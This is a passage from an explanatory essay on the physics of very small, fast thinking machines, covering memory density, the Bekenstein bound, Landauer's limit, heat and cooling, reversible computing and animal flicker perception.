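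The physicist and writer Robert Forward developed the idea in his novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980). His aliens, the cheela, are the size of sesame seeds and live on the surface of a neutron star, where gravity is 67 billion times as strong as on Earth. Many generations pass within hours, and their physics overtakes ours within days. Robert Freitas had included similar beings in *Xenology* (1979). Clément Vidal explains in *The Beginning and the End* (2013) that Freitas divided possible life into four classes, one for each basic force of nature, and put life based on nuclear forces inside neutron stars.

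Drake's comparison with molecules has a weakness, because nuclei don't join the way atoms do. Each atom in a molecule keeps its own nucleus and bonds with only a few neighbours, so a long molecule can preserve a sequence, as DNA does. When two nuclei join, their nucleons mix in a single drop, and nothing about the drop shows what went into it. Nuclear pasta is the nearest thing to a macronucleus in current theory. Caplan and Horowitz compare its shapes to those that fatty molecules form in cell membranes, which don't store a cell's genes.

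A more recent proposal places life inside ordinary stars and gives it a better way to store a sequence. *Can Self-Replicating Species Flourish in the Interior of a Star?* (Anchordoqui and Chudnovsky, 2020) starts from three requirements for life. It must be able to encode information, its information carriers must copy themselves faster than they fall apart, and it needs a supply of usable energy, which a star clearly has.

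To encode information, they propose using cosmic strings, extremely thin threads that may have formed as the early universe cooled, and magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole. Some theories allow monopoles to sit along a string like beads on a necklace. With one type of monopole, the beads would have to alternate between north and south, so their order could not encode information. Other theories allow four types of "semipoles", which could be arranged in many different orders. Two such necklaces might pair up like the strands of DNA.

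Nobody has observed a cosmic string or a monopole. If the strings formed at the energy the two physicists assume, creating one would take an energy density ten billion times that of CERN's collisions. The physicists decline to say how a necklace could copy itself, so their proposal covers only storage. Astronomers could test it by looking for stars that cool faster than they should, because life inside a star would use some of its energy and help carry heat outwards. The physicists mention the star HD 139139, which dimmed 28 times in 87 days with no regular pattern, but they call life "a very long shot" as the cause. In *Dragon's Egg*, a post named after Forward's novel, the astrophysicist Brian Koberlein notes that stars that cool too fast have simpler explanations and that there is no evidence for nuclear life.

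*Emergent Complexity in Nuclear Reaction Networks* (Maldonado-Lang and Vidal, 2026) applies a mathematical theory of reaction networks to the nuclear reactions in stars. It works out which sets of nuclei can sustain themselves, meaning that their reactions replace whatever they use up. One example is the cycle in which carbon helps turn hydrogen into helium and comes out unchanged. This approach requires no undiscovered particles. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations, lists this work alongside the necklace proposal as a possible route to life unlike Earth's.

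A self-sustaining set of nuclear reactions is a kind of organisation, but it depends on the average mixture of nuclei in a large volume of hot gas, where no single nucleus has a fixed place, so it isn't a small component. If two different sets could sustain themselves under the same conditions, which one was running could represent a bit. In a star like the Sun the bit would switch very slowly, because one turn of the carbon cycle there takes many millions of years.

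## How much information fits into a small volume

De Garis's factor of 10^24 includes a factor of 10^18 for the extra parts that fit into a block. Those parts add memory only if each one can hold a bit and the rest of the machine can read it. This half of his argument is easier to check than the half about speed, because researchers have already stored bits in single atoms and physicists have calculated the most information any region of space could hold.

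### Flash, DNA and single atoms

Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, stores data as electric charge in cells. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) describes a chip with 332 layers of cells, each holding four bits. The chip stores 37.6 billion bits per square millimetre, a record for this type of flash. That is about a thousand times the density of TSMC's newest on-chip memory. At that density, one bit for each component of the model network would take up about 270 square centimetres, less than half a sheet of A4 paper. If each layer is about 50 nanometres thick, the layers hold 2 × 10^15 bits per cubic centimetre, and each bit takes up the space of 20 million silicon atoms.

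The chip writes more than 85 megabytes a second, so filling its two trillion bits takes about 50 minutes. Kioxia (2026) lists the technology's data connection at 4.8 billion bits a second.

DNA is far denser. Each of its letters is one of four bases, so it can store up to two bits. In *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval*, Organick, Chen and colleagues (2020) diluted a pool of DNA to find how few copies of each strand they needed to recover a file. They needed about ten on average, because with fewer they lost too many strands by chance. That gives 17 exabytes (17 billion gigabytes) per gram, or 1.4 × 10^20 bits. With a single copy of each strand and two bits per letter, the maximum would be 455 exabytes per gram. In *Electric field–guided random-access DNA data storage*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2026) cite 22.6 exabytes per gram for a newer method that packs the DNA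 into microscopic spheres.

These figures include only the weight of the DNA. Organick and colleagues used a dilute solution containing the equivalent of about 150 gigabytes per microlitre, mostly as random strands in place of data. That is about 10^15 bits per cubic centimetre, roughly half the density of the flash layers.

DNA is also slow to read. According to Lim and colleagues, preparing a sample for sequencing typically takes six hours. They cut this to 50 minutes with a chip that uses electric fields to copy chosen strands. *Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes newer codes that mix the four bases in different proportions and store more than two bits per synthesis step. But each letter then needs many molecules, so the codes reduce the number of synthesis steps without saving space.

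In *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016) stored bits by moving single atoms. They covered copper with a single layer of chlorine atoms that had some gaps, then used the tip of a scanning microscope to slide atoms into neighbouring gaps. An atom above a gap stood for 1, and a gap above an atom stood for 0. The memory held 8,128 bits at 0.78 bits per square nanometre. That is about 20 times the density of the flash chip, even though the memory used one layer of atoms and the chip has 332 layers of cells. The pattern lasted at least 44 hours at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Reading a block of 64 bits took about a minute, and rewriting it took two.

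The smallest magnetic bit is a single holmium atom on a film of magnesium oxide, whose magnetism points up or down. In *Reading and Writing Single-Atom Magnets*, Natterer, Yang and colleagues (2016) wrote two such bits with pulses of current at 1.2 kelvin and saw no unwanted flips for several hours. In *Thermal and magnetic field stability of holmium single atom magnets*, Natterer, Donati and colleagues (2017) found that the atoms kept their states for many minutes at 35 kelvin but began to flip by themselves at 45 kelvin. Above 50 kelvin, the atoms moved off their sites and no longer worked as memory.

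Adachi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Based Reading and Writing of Individual Single-Atom Magnets*, avoided the heat that currents produce. They read an atom by measuring the magnetic force on a nearby tip, and wrote to it by bringing the tip closer until the atom flipped. Preparing, reading, flipping and rereading one bit took just over a minute.

A bit made of one atom still needs space around it. The two holmium atoms in the 2016 experiment were about 1.2 nanometres apart, and a grid with that spacing would hold 0.7 bits per square nanometre, slightly fewer than the chlorine memory. In *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface*, Bennewitz, Crain and colleagues stored each bit as the presence or absence of one silicon atom, but gave each bit an area of 20 atoms so that it wouldn't affect neighbouring bits.

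| Memory | Density | Temperature | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 332 layers | 0.038 bits per square nanometre | room temperature | writes 680 million bits a second |
| Silicon atoms | 0.39 bits per square nanometre | room temperature | reads 120 bits a second |
| Chlorine atoms and gaps | 0.78 bits per square nanometre | up to 77 kelvin | reads about one bit a second |
| Holmium atoms | 0.7 bits per square nanometre, in a grid | up to about 35 kelvin | about a minute to read and rewrite one bit |
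| DNA | 1.4 × 10^20 bits per gram | room temperature | 50 minutes to six hours before sequencing starts |

### Why small bits are slow to read

Bennewitz and colleagues explain that a smaller bit gives a weaker signal, which takes longer to distinguish from random noise. Their microscope read each atom with a current of 0.2 billionths of an ampere. At that current, only about 200 electrons cross the gap in 160 nanoseconds, and random variation in that number limits reading to about six million points a second.

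The microscope took 500 microseconds for each point, about 3,000 times as long, so most of the delay came from the equipment. Kalff and colleagues expect that faster electronics could read their memory at a million bits a second. Even then, one tip would take 32 years to read 10^15 bits, one for each component of the model network. At the speed they achieved, it would take about 30 million years.

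More tips would help, but a tip is much larger than a bit. Bennewitz and colleagues mention an array of 1,024 tips spaced 92 micrometres apart. If that array read the chlorine memory, each tip would have to read about seven billion bits, taking nearly two hours at a million bits a second. Cells also read DNA slowly. A bacterium copies a gene at about 60 letters a second, or 120 bits, the same rate as the silicon memory. It compensates by running many copies of the copying machinery at once.

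A thinking machine uses its memory constantly, so its volume has to include the devices that read that memory. De Garis's calculation treats every part as a working component, but in the densest memories built so far, almost all the parts are idle while a much larger device reads them one at a time.

### From molecules to nuclear matter

In 1999, Sandberg estimated how many bits different kinds of matter could hold. For molecules, he used a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler in which a hydrogen or fluorine atom at each position on a carbon chain represents 0 or 1. Drexler allowed about ten atoms per bit, including the reading equipment. For white dwarf matter, Sandberg assumed that each carbon nucleus could store one bit, and for nuclear matter, that each bit would take a few quarks or nucleons.

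| Material | Sandberg's estimate, bits per cubic centimetre | Recalculated | Bits per gram, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules, ten atoms per bit | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^22 at the density of diamond | 5 × 10^21 |
| White dwarf matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^29 | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Nuclear matter, one bit per nucleon | 10^40 | 1.6 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^23 |

His first two estimates hold up well. DNA's theoretical maximum, 3.6 × 10^21 bits per gram, is close to the molecular figure.

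Sandberg's estimate that nuclear matter could store 10^40 bits per cubic centimetre is too high, probably because he mixed up the units. He gives the density of a neutron star as about 10^17 grams per cubic centimetre, but the usual figure is about 10^17 kilograms per cubic metre, which is a thousand times less. At his density, a cubic centimetre would contain 6 × 10^40 nucleons, and a few nucleons per bit would give 10^40 bits. Real nuclear matter has 1.6 × 10^38 nucleons per cubic centimetre, so at one bit per nucleon it would store about 60 times less than he estimated.

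His figure of 10^60 bits for a whole neutron star is also too high. A star of two or three solar masses contains only about 3 × 10^57 nucleons, regardless of its density.

If each atom in diamond and each nucleon in nuclear matter could hold one bit, nuclear matter would hold about 10^15 times as much information per cubic centimetre. Most of that gain comes from its greater mass, since a cubic centimetre of nuclear matter weighs about 270 million tonnes. Per gram, it would hold only 12 times as much as diamond, because a carbon atom contains 12 nucleons.

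Even one bit per nucleon is optimistic, whether or not engineers could build anything from nuclear matter. Its nucleons move freely, so their positions can't store a lasting pattern. Storing information in their energies instead would mean raising many of them out of the lowest states. By the standard formula for such matter, having enough different states to store one bit per nucleon takes about 2 MeV per nucleon, equivalent to heating the material to 60 billion degrees.

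### The Bekenstein bound

The Bekenstein bound counts every state that an object of a given size and energy could be in, so unlike estimates such as Sandberg's, it doesn't depend on what a designer chooses to use as a bit.

The limit on how much information fits into a small volume came out of a puzzle about black holes. In *The Limits of Information*, Bekenstein recalls that in 1971 his supervisor, John Wheeler, asked what happens when someone throws lukewarm tea into a black hole. The total entropy of the world should never fall, but the tea's entropy seems to disappear. Bekenstein proposed that the hole has an entropy of its own, proportional to the area of its horizon, the surface from which nothing can return. Stephen Hawking opposed the idea until he discovered in 1974 that black holes give off heat. His result fixed the entropy at a quarter of the horizon's area, measured in squares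 one Planck length (1.6 × 10^-35 metre) wide.

In *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes*, Bekenstein describes how he used this to limit the entropy of ordinary objects:

1. Slowly lower an object of radius R and energy E to the edge of a black hole, and let it fall in.
2. The horizon's area grows by at least 8πGER/c⁴.
3. A quarter of that area, divided by the Planck length squared (Għ/c³), gives an increase in the hole's entropy of 2πER/ħc.
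4. The object's entropy has gone from the outside world. For total entropy not to fall, the object can't have had more than the hole gained.

Dividing by ln 2 turns this into bits:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

The gravitational constant, G, cancels out, so the limit also applies to objects with negligible gravity. If E = mc², the limit is 2.6 × 10^43 × m × R bits, where m is the object's mass in kilograms and R is in metres.

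Sandberg explains the bound using quantum uncertainty rather than black holes. An object with limited size and energy has a limited range of positions and speeds, and because of quantum uncertainty, that range can't be divided into ever finer steps. Fitting more distinguishable states into the same space requires shorter waves, which have more energy.

Physicists have challenged the bound with hypothetical systems that seem to have too many states for their energy. Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work?* examines several of these and gives a reason why each fails. One challenge is that if nature had enough kinds of very light particle, the choice of particle could itself store information. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that gravity prevents this, but their argument relies on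 unproved conjectures.

A more precise version of the bound has been proved. It limits how different an object's state can be from empty space, and *Relative entropy for $\lambda \phi^4$ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) credits it to Roberto Longo. A similar version by Horacio Casini is widely accepted, although *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) points out that it doesn't fully capture Bekenstein's original idea of a limit set by size and energy alone. The bound's exact meaning is therefore less settled than its formula suggests, but no known object violates it.

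### A hydrogen atom and a proton

A hydrogen atom has a mass of 1.67 × 10^-27 kilograms and a radius of about 10^-10 metre, so its limit is

2.6 × 10^43 × 1.67 × 10^-27 × 10^-10 ≈ 4 million bits

A proton has almost the same mass but is about 100,000 times narrower. With a radius of 10^-15 metre the formula gives 43 bits, and with the measured radius of 0.84 × 10^-15 metre it gives 36. (Sandberg prints 44.)

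Neither a proton nor a hydrogen atom can store nearly that much. A proton at rest has two spin states, so it can store one bit. Its next state takes about 290 MeV to reach and lasts only around 10^-23 seconds. In a hydrogen atom at its lowest energy level, the proton and the electron each have two spin states, so the atom can store two bits.

*Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information* explains that hydrogen's infinitely many higher levels don't break the bound, because highly excited atoms are much larger and so have a higher limit. Even at the next level up, the atom is about four times as wide, too large for the radius in the calculation.

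The bound is much higher than these real figures because it counts all the energy in the particle's mass, as if a designer could rearrange it freely. The physicist Frank Tipler, who makes the same two calculations in *Genesis*, writes that "the mass of the hydrogen is not being used efficiently". He also cites work suggesting that the bound is at least 100 times too high.

For one bit per nucleon, then, the Bekenstein bound is no obstacle. It becomes a serious one at smaller scales, because the limit depends on radius multiplied by energy. If an object's energy stays the same and its radius falls by a factor of a million, its limit falls by a million too. To keep even one bit, a region must contain more energy as it shrinks:

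| Radius of region | Least energy for one bit |
|---|---|
| 10^-10 metre (an atom) | 220 eV |
| 0.84 × 10^-15 metre (a proton) | 26 MeV |
| 10^-18 metre (de Garis's attotech) | 22 GeV, the energy in the mass of 23 protons |
| 10^-21 metre (zeptotech) | 22,000 GeV |

### Why the final limit is an area

Adding energy to a small region can allow it to hold more bits, but enough energy turns the region into a black hole. A sphere of radius R collapses when its mass reaches Rc²/2G. Putting that mass into the Bekenstein bound gives a limit proportional to R², equal to the entropy of a black hole of that size. The most information a region can hold therefore depends on its surface area rather than its volume.

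Hsu reaches the same limit by considering a shell of energy that closes in on an object at the speed of light, with just enough energy to turn everything inside it into a black hole. The object can't react before the shell arrives, so the black hole forms whatever state the object was in. Since entropy can't fall, the object must have had no more entropy than the black hole it became.

For a ball one centimetre across, the area limit is about 4 × 10^65 bits. A black hole that size would reach the limit, but it would weigh more than half as much as the Earth. For a ball of water that size, the Bekenstein bound is far lower, at about 7 × 10^37 bits.

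The area limit also shows that de Garis's method of counting parts overestimates capacity at the Planck scale. The same ball has room for about 10^98 cubes one Planck length wide, so his method implies that it can hold about 10^98 bits. *Holography as an Information Principle in Quantum Gravity* (2026) describes an argument by the physicist Gerard 't Hooft that rules this out. Most of the arrangements counted this way contain so much energy that they would already have collapsed into a black hole larger than the region.

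### More bits per volume, but fewer in total

Smaller parts can store more information in each cubic centimetre, so this part of the density argument holds, but the extra storage takes more energy. In Lloyd's gas of radiation, the number of bits is proportional to V^(1/4) × E^(3/4), where V is volume and E is energy. If each bit's share of a fixed volume is 1/k as wide, the volume holds k^3 times as many bits but needs k^4 times as much energy.

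Under De Garis's rule, performance also rises by a factor of k^4. At this limit, his block would perform k^4 times as many operations because it contained k^4 times as much energy, and the smaller parts would not increase the number of operations per joule. Ordinary matter falls far short of the limit, so there is some room to improve before this applies.

The energy needed rises steeply as the parts get smaller. A centimetre-wide ball of attotech, with one bit in every cube 10^-18 metres wide, would need roughly the energy contained in the Moon's mass. A ball of zeptotech the same size would collapse into a black hole.

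A smaller machine with the same energy stores less information. If Lloyd's gas were compressed to a millionth of its width with its energy unchanged, it would store 3 × 10^13 times as many bits per cubic centimetre but 32,000 times fewer in total. A mind designed to store as much as possible with a given amount of energy should therefore be spread out, but its signals would then take longer to cross it.

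## Heat and errors in small, fast computers

A smaller machine has shorter signal delays, but it also has less surface through which to lose the heat that computing generates throughout its volume. If the model network halves in width and keeps working at the same rate, it has to lose the same amount of heat through a quarter of the surface.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer can release when it erases one bit. This amount, now called the Landauer limit, is

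kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

Lloyd explains why erasing a bit produces heat. Resetting a bit to 0 turns two possible states into one. Under the laws of physics, two different states of the world never merge, so a trace of the old value must survive somewhere. The trace can move to another bit, in which case the information has only been moved, or pass into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) lists tests since 2012 of the limit on how little heat erasure can produce, using nanomagnets, single atoms, superconducting circuits and other systems.

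The Landauer limit assumes very slow erasure. A review, *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), explains that erasing a bit in a finite time releases more heat. For one simple model of a bit, *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) gives the extra heat as about 2.6ħ divided by the time taken. This is about 10 per cent of the limit for an erasure lasting a picosecond, and nearly three times the limit for one lasting 33 femtoseconds.

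### A cubic millimetre of components

With components 10 nanometres wide, the model network fills a cubic millimetre, and signal delay would let it think 3 × 10^10 times faster than a person. Suppose that each step erases one bit at the room-temperature Landauer limit, and that the components give off no other heat. The network then releases

10^15 × 3 × 10^10 × 2.9 × 10^-21 ≈ 87,000 watts

or about as much as thirty electric kettles. Its six faces have a total area of six square millimetres. To radiate that much heat they would have to be at about 22,000 kelvin, nearly four times as hot as the Sun's surface. Even this is too optimistic, because the Landauer limit rises with temperature. The heat produced and the heat radiated would balance only at about 95,000 kelvin, with the network releasing 27 megawatts.

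A flowing coolant can remove heat at much lower temperatures. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary chip that releases 100 watts from one square centimetre, or 1 watt per square millimetre. If every face of the cube could lose heat at that rate, the network could release six watts. That is enough for 2.1 × 10^21 erasures a second at the Landauer limit, or a speed-up of about two million.

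Current chips use roughly 10^-16 joules for each switch, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit. With such chips, the network running at full speed would release three gigawatts of heat, the output of about three large nuclear reactors. With six watts of cooling, it could think only 60 times faster than a person. This assumes that each step takes only one switch. If a step took 1,000 switches, the network would produce 100 watts at human speed, and to stay within six watts it would have to think about 17 times more slowly than a person.

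### The best size for a fast mind

For a network with a fixed number of components and a fixed rate of cooling per square millimetre, the speed-up that heat allows is proportional to the square of the width, while the speed-up that signal delay allows is inversely proportional to the width. The network runs fastest at the width where these two limits are equal.

The table assumes one signal crossing per reaction, signals at light speed, and cooling of 1 watt per square millimetre on every face.

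| Width of network | Speed-up allowed by signal delay | Speed-up allowed by heat, at the Landauer limit | Speed-up allowed by heat, at 10^-16 joules per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 cm | 38 million | 1.3 × 10^12 | 38 million |
| 2.4 cm | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 35,000 |
| 1 mm (10-nanometre components) | 30 billion | 2 million | 60 |
| 18 micrometres (atoms, as in diamond) | 1.7 × 10^12 | 700 | 0.02 |
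| 0.18 nanometres (nucleons) | 1.7 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-12 |

At the Landauer limit, the network would run fastest at a width of 2.4 centimetres, close to Wilczek's inch. It would then be 1.2 billion times faster than a person and release 3.5 kilowatts of heat. With the switching energy of current chips, the best width is 79 centimetres, and a smaller network would be slower. The nucleon-sized version would need 17 days for a reaction that takes a person a tenth of a second.

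A coolant that worked ten times better would make the fastest possible network only about twice as fast, because the best width depends on the cube root of the cooling rate. A wider network does have room for coolant pipes between its components, unlike a smaller one.

Sandberg works out a similar limit for a sphere that cools only by radiation. If each cubic metre produces P watts, the heat produced equals the heat radiated when

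radius = 3σT⁴/P

where σ is the constant that relates a surface's temperature to the heat it radiates. Sandberg takes 1,000 kelvin as the highest temperature molecular machinery could stand, which gives a maximum radius of 170/P kilometres. At one watt per cubic centimetre, for example, the sphere could be 17 centimetres in radius.

His example of a fast machine stores 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre and erases each one 10^15 times a second. It would release 2.8 million watts per cubic centimetre and vaporise, even though its density is very low, a millionth of the cubic-millimetre network's. Each bit occupies a cubic micrometre, and at 1,000 kelvin the surface of a cube that size could radiate only about an eighth of the heat from its one bit.

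Erasing a bit can release less heat in a colder computer. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, the Landauer limit is a hundred times lower than at room temperature. Cooling a computer in a warm place doesn't reduce the total heat, because even an ideal refrigerator would release at least the room-temperature amount into its surroundings. A machine in deep space would avoid this problem, but cold surfaces radiate very little heat. The rate of erasure a surface can support is proportional to the cube of its temperature, so it is a million times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300, which makes cold better suited to a large, slow mind than a small, fast one.

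### Computing without erasing

The usual reply to these figures is Bennett's result that a computer doesn't have to erase anything. An ordinary AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs all output 0. Lloyd describes a replacement, the Toffoli gate, which leaves two of its three inputs unchanged and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original values, so no information is lost.

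A long calculation done this way fills the memory with intermediate results. Bennett's solution is to copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards, which returns everything else to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the computer needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results in the meantime.

A reversible computer with less memory must repeat parts of the calculation. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) analyses a computer that saves complete copies of its state as it works. With room for eight copies, it can complete at most 128 stages without erasing any copies. Room for each additional copy doubles the number of stages it can complete but nearly triples the number of steps it must take.

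Reversible steps also produce heat, in inverse proportion to the time each one takes. If the computer runs fast enough, a reversible step can release more heat than an erasure, and erasing everything then produces the least heat. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that at slower speeds, the best plan for a long calculation is to work reversibly for a certain number of stages, erase one copy and repeat. With eight copies, the best number of stages is seven if an erasure releases five times as much heat as a reversible step, and 22 if it releases 50 times as much.

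The same trade-off applies to the wires in a chip. Charging a wire suddenly wastes as much energy as the wire stores. If the voltage rises gradually, taking twice as long halves the loss, and the circuit can later return most of the stored energy to the power supply. This method, called adiabatic operation, trades speed for energy "roughly one for one", according to *RENESIS* (2026), a study of software for designing such circuits. *RENESIS* also states that a circuit can recover the energy only by undoing the step that stored it. Erasing a bit in an ordinary chip therefore dissipates the full switching energy, which is far above the Landauer limit.

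Hannah Earley, a founder of the chip company Vaire, points out in an article by FirstPrinciples that running a reversible chip at half speed halves both the heat released per operation and the number of operations a second. The chip therefore uses a quarter of the power. As with ordinary processors, two slow chips can replace one fast one, and here they use half the power. Reversible computing is therefore a good way to increase throughput, but it saves the most energy when serial speed is low.

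Reversible computing also doesn't remove the need to slow down as a network shrinks. If a reversible network keeps the same components but becomes half as wide, it can shed only a quarter as much heat, so it has to run at half its original speed, whereas a network that erases a bit at every step would have to run at a quarter.

### Measured savings

The lowest measured losses come from superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance at very low temperatures. In *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025) built a ring of 256 superconducting switches and ran it at 4.2 kelvin, where the Landauer limit is 4 × 10^-23 joules. Tiny whirls of current, each representing a bit, travelled around the ring. Moving a bit past one switch took less energy than the Landauer limit, as long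 as each lap lasted at least 0.7 nanoseconds. This is possible because the limit applies to erasing information, and the ring moves information without erasing it.

The ring also doesn't calculate anything. The team built another ring that included devices intended for reversible logic, and it used at least 16 times the limit, probably because the whirls moved unevenly between the two kinds of switch. The components aren't small either, as the switches in the first ring are 50 micrometres apart, a thousand times the spacing of transistors in Intel's latest process.

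In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a single vortex, or magnetic whirl, in a thin niobium film. The vortex could settle in either of two nearby positions, which would stand for 0 and 1. An alternating current pushed it back and forth while a magnetic microscope tracked it. In the best pair of positions, the work per cycle was as low as four times the Landauer limit at 300 cycles a second, and about ten times greater than that at 100,000. The experiment did not erase a bit, so the team used simulations to estimate the energy needed for erasure, which was less than ten times the limit.

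Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a claimed million-fold advantage over present chips and notes that refrigeration reduces it considerably. Even an ideal refrigerator would release about 71 joules into a room for every joule it removed at 4.2 kelvin. That would reduce the advantage to 14,000-fold at best, and real refrigerators are much less efficient.

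Results in ordinary silicon are more modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Earley told eeNews Europe (*vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*) that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple. A 30 per cent saving would hardly change the model network's speed, since heat would be a serious problem even at the Landauer limit and current chips produce 35,000 times as much.

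Running more slowly can't remove every loss. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) explains that a circuit that breaks the rules of adiabatic operation loses a fixed amount of energy each cycle, however gradually the voltage changes. Adiabatic gates also charge and discharge every cycle, whereas many gates in an ordinary chip stay idle. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) found that a standard type of computer memory could not reach the Landauer limit even when operated extremely slowly.

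According to DeBenedictis, about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic silicon chips, but none has led to a commercially useful one. He blames the inductors, the coils that store the recovered energy between cycles, because ordinary ones waste too much of it. Superconducting inductors waste less, but converting a high-end AI chip would take hundreds of layers of them.

### Why correcting errors releases heat

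Even a perfect reversible computer would have to correct errors caused by noise. Sandberg points out that error correction can't be reversible, because it turns several faulty states into the same correct one. The computer has to erase the information about what went wrong, which releases at least the Landauer limit of energy as heat for each wrong bit.

Correcting errors produces little heat when components are slow and stable. In Sandberg's model, the chance that heat flips a bit is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier between the bit's states. With a barrier of 10^-19 joules, about the strength of a molecular bond, this factor is roughly 3 × 10^-11 at room temperature. If correcting errors were its only source of heat, the cubic-millimetre network could run at full speed on six watts with up to one error per 14,000 steps. A real machine would produce more heat because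 it would also have to erase the results of checks that found no error.

Lloyd's one-litre computer would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second at 590 million degrees. Lloyd assumes that it gets rid of its errors as radiation at the same temperature. Its surface could then radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits a second, so the computer would overheat if it made much more than one error in 10^10 operations. At that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun, and would need the same amount of power supplied to it. It would use the energy equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concludes that such a computer should run more slowly than physics allows.

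He also finds that the highest tolerable error rate is about two divided by the delay ratio, because errors occur throughout the volume but can't leave it faster than light. A smaller machine can therefore tolerate a higher rate. Compressing the one-litre machine to a millionth of its width, with its energy unchanged, would raise the tolerable rate about 32-fold, but would also make the machine hot enough to radiate a million times as much power as the Sun.

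Reversible computing poses a further difficulty for any mind that observes the world. Sandberg notes that a computer can undo its own steps but not the events it has observed in the outside world. It must either store every observation forever or eventually erase some.

### Nuclear computers at a billion degrees

Nuclear matter might avoid some of these problems by running hot. Sandberg puts the strength of a nuclear bond at about 10^-12 joules, ten million times that of a molecular bond, and estimates that nuclear bonds would be stable up to 10^10 kelvin. The number of erasures a surface can support rises with the cube of its temperature, so heating the surface from 1,000 to 10^10 kelvin would multiply that number by 10^21.

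De Garis could fairly use this argument. At 10^10 kelvin, the nucleon-sized model network could radiate enough heat to run at roughly a trillion times human speed. The atom-sized version, at 1,000 kelvin, could run at only 12 times human speed.

But the nuclear network would release 10^14 watts, about five times humanity's total power use, from a space the size of one atom. Converting all its mass to energy would power it for about a nanosecond, so it would need a constant supply from outside. Sandberg's formula gives an error factor of about one in 1,400. The temperature is probably also too high for the components to survive, since iron nuclei break up at around 10^10 kelvin in the cores of collapsing stars.

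Nuclear switches also handle much more energy. At Sandberg's natural time for nuclear switching, each switch needs about 2.4 × 10^-11 joules. To lose no more than the room-temperature Landauer limit, a switch would have to recover all but one part in eight billion of that energy.

At the slower rate of 2 × 10^21 changes a second, which a nuclear component might survive, the formula for fast erasure gives about 5 × 10^-13 joules of extra heat per erasure. A single component that erased a bit at every change would release about a gigawatt. Using the formula at such speeds is a rough guess. According to the formula, a component that runs a million times faster erases a million times as many bits per second, each with a million times as much extra heat, so it releases 10^12 times as much extra heat per second.

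A cooler nuclear network would be more practical. At 10^9 kelvin, heat would cause almost no errors, and the network could still think about a billion times faster than a person while releasing 11 gigawatts. The 2.4-centimetre network of ordinary matter could reach the same speed at room temperature with 3.5 kilowatts, if its components worked at the Landauer limit. The nuclear network needs about three million times as much power because each erasure takes that much more energy at 10^9 kelvin.

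## Whether faster parts make a faster mind

If a designer could build and cool a machine with very small, fast components, it would think faster than a machine with slower ones only if component speed limits the speed of thought. The two kinds of thinking system available for testing this are brains, which vary enormously in size across animals, and AI models, which have run on several generations of shrinking transistors.

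### Small animals and flickering lights

Flies are hard to swat, which suggests that small animals may live at a faster pace. The best evidence comes from flickering lights. A lamp that flashes fast enough looks steady. Biologists call this threshold the critical flicker fusion frequency, and for people it is about 60 flashes a second.

Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected published measurements for 34 species of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. Some of the studies trained animals to respond when a flickering light began to look steady, while others recorded the electrical response of the retina. They compared the results with each species' body mass, its metabolic rate per gram and whether it was active in bright or dim light.

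Small animals with fast metabolisms saw faster flicker, but the effect of size was weak. An extra 10 kilograms of body mass lowered the fastest flicker an animal could see by about 2 flashes a second. A tenfold higher metabolic rate raised it by about 13, and living in dim light lowered it by about 41, as much as an extra 200 kilograms would. A 14-kilogram dog could see 80 flashes a second, while a 71-gram eel could see only 14. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* uses Healy's results to predict 95 to 97 flashes a second for three songbirds weighing 11 to 15 grams, which is about 20 per cent more than the dog, though the birds are about a thousand times lighter.

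Seeing faster flicker also doesn't mean thinking faster. The retinal recordings measured the eye's response before the brain had processed the signal. Healy and colleagues' explanation for their result is that large animals can't turn quickly, so they gain little from very fast vision, which uses more energy. The brain also seems to have no central clock that a faster eye could speed up. According to *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception*, different regions keep time for different tasks.

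### Large brains with fast rhythms

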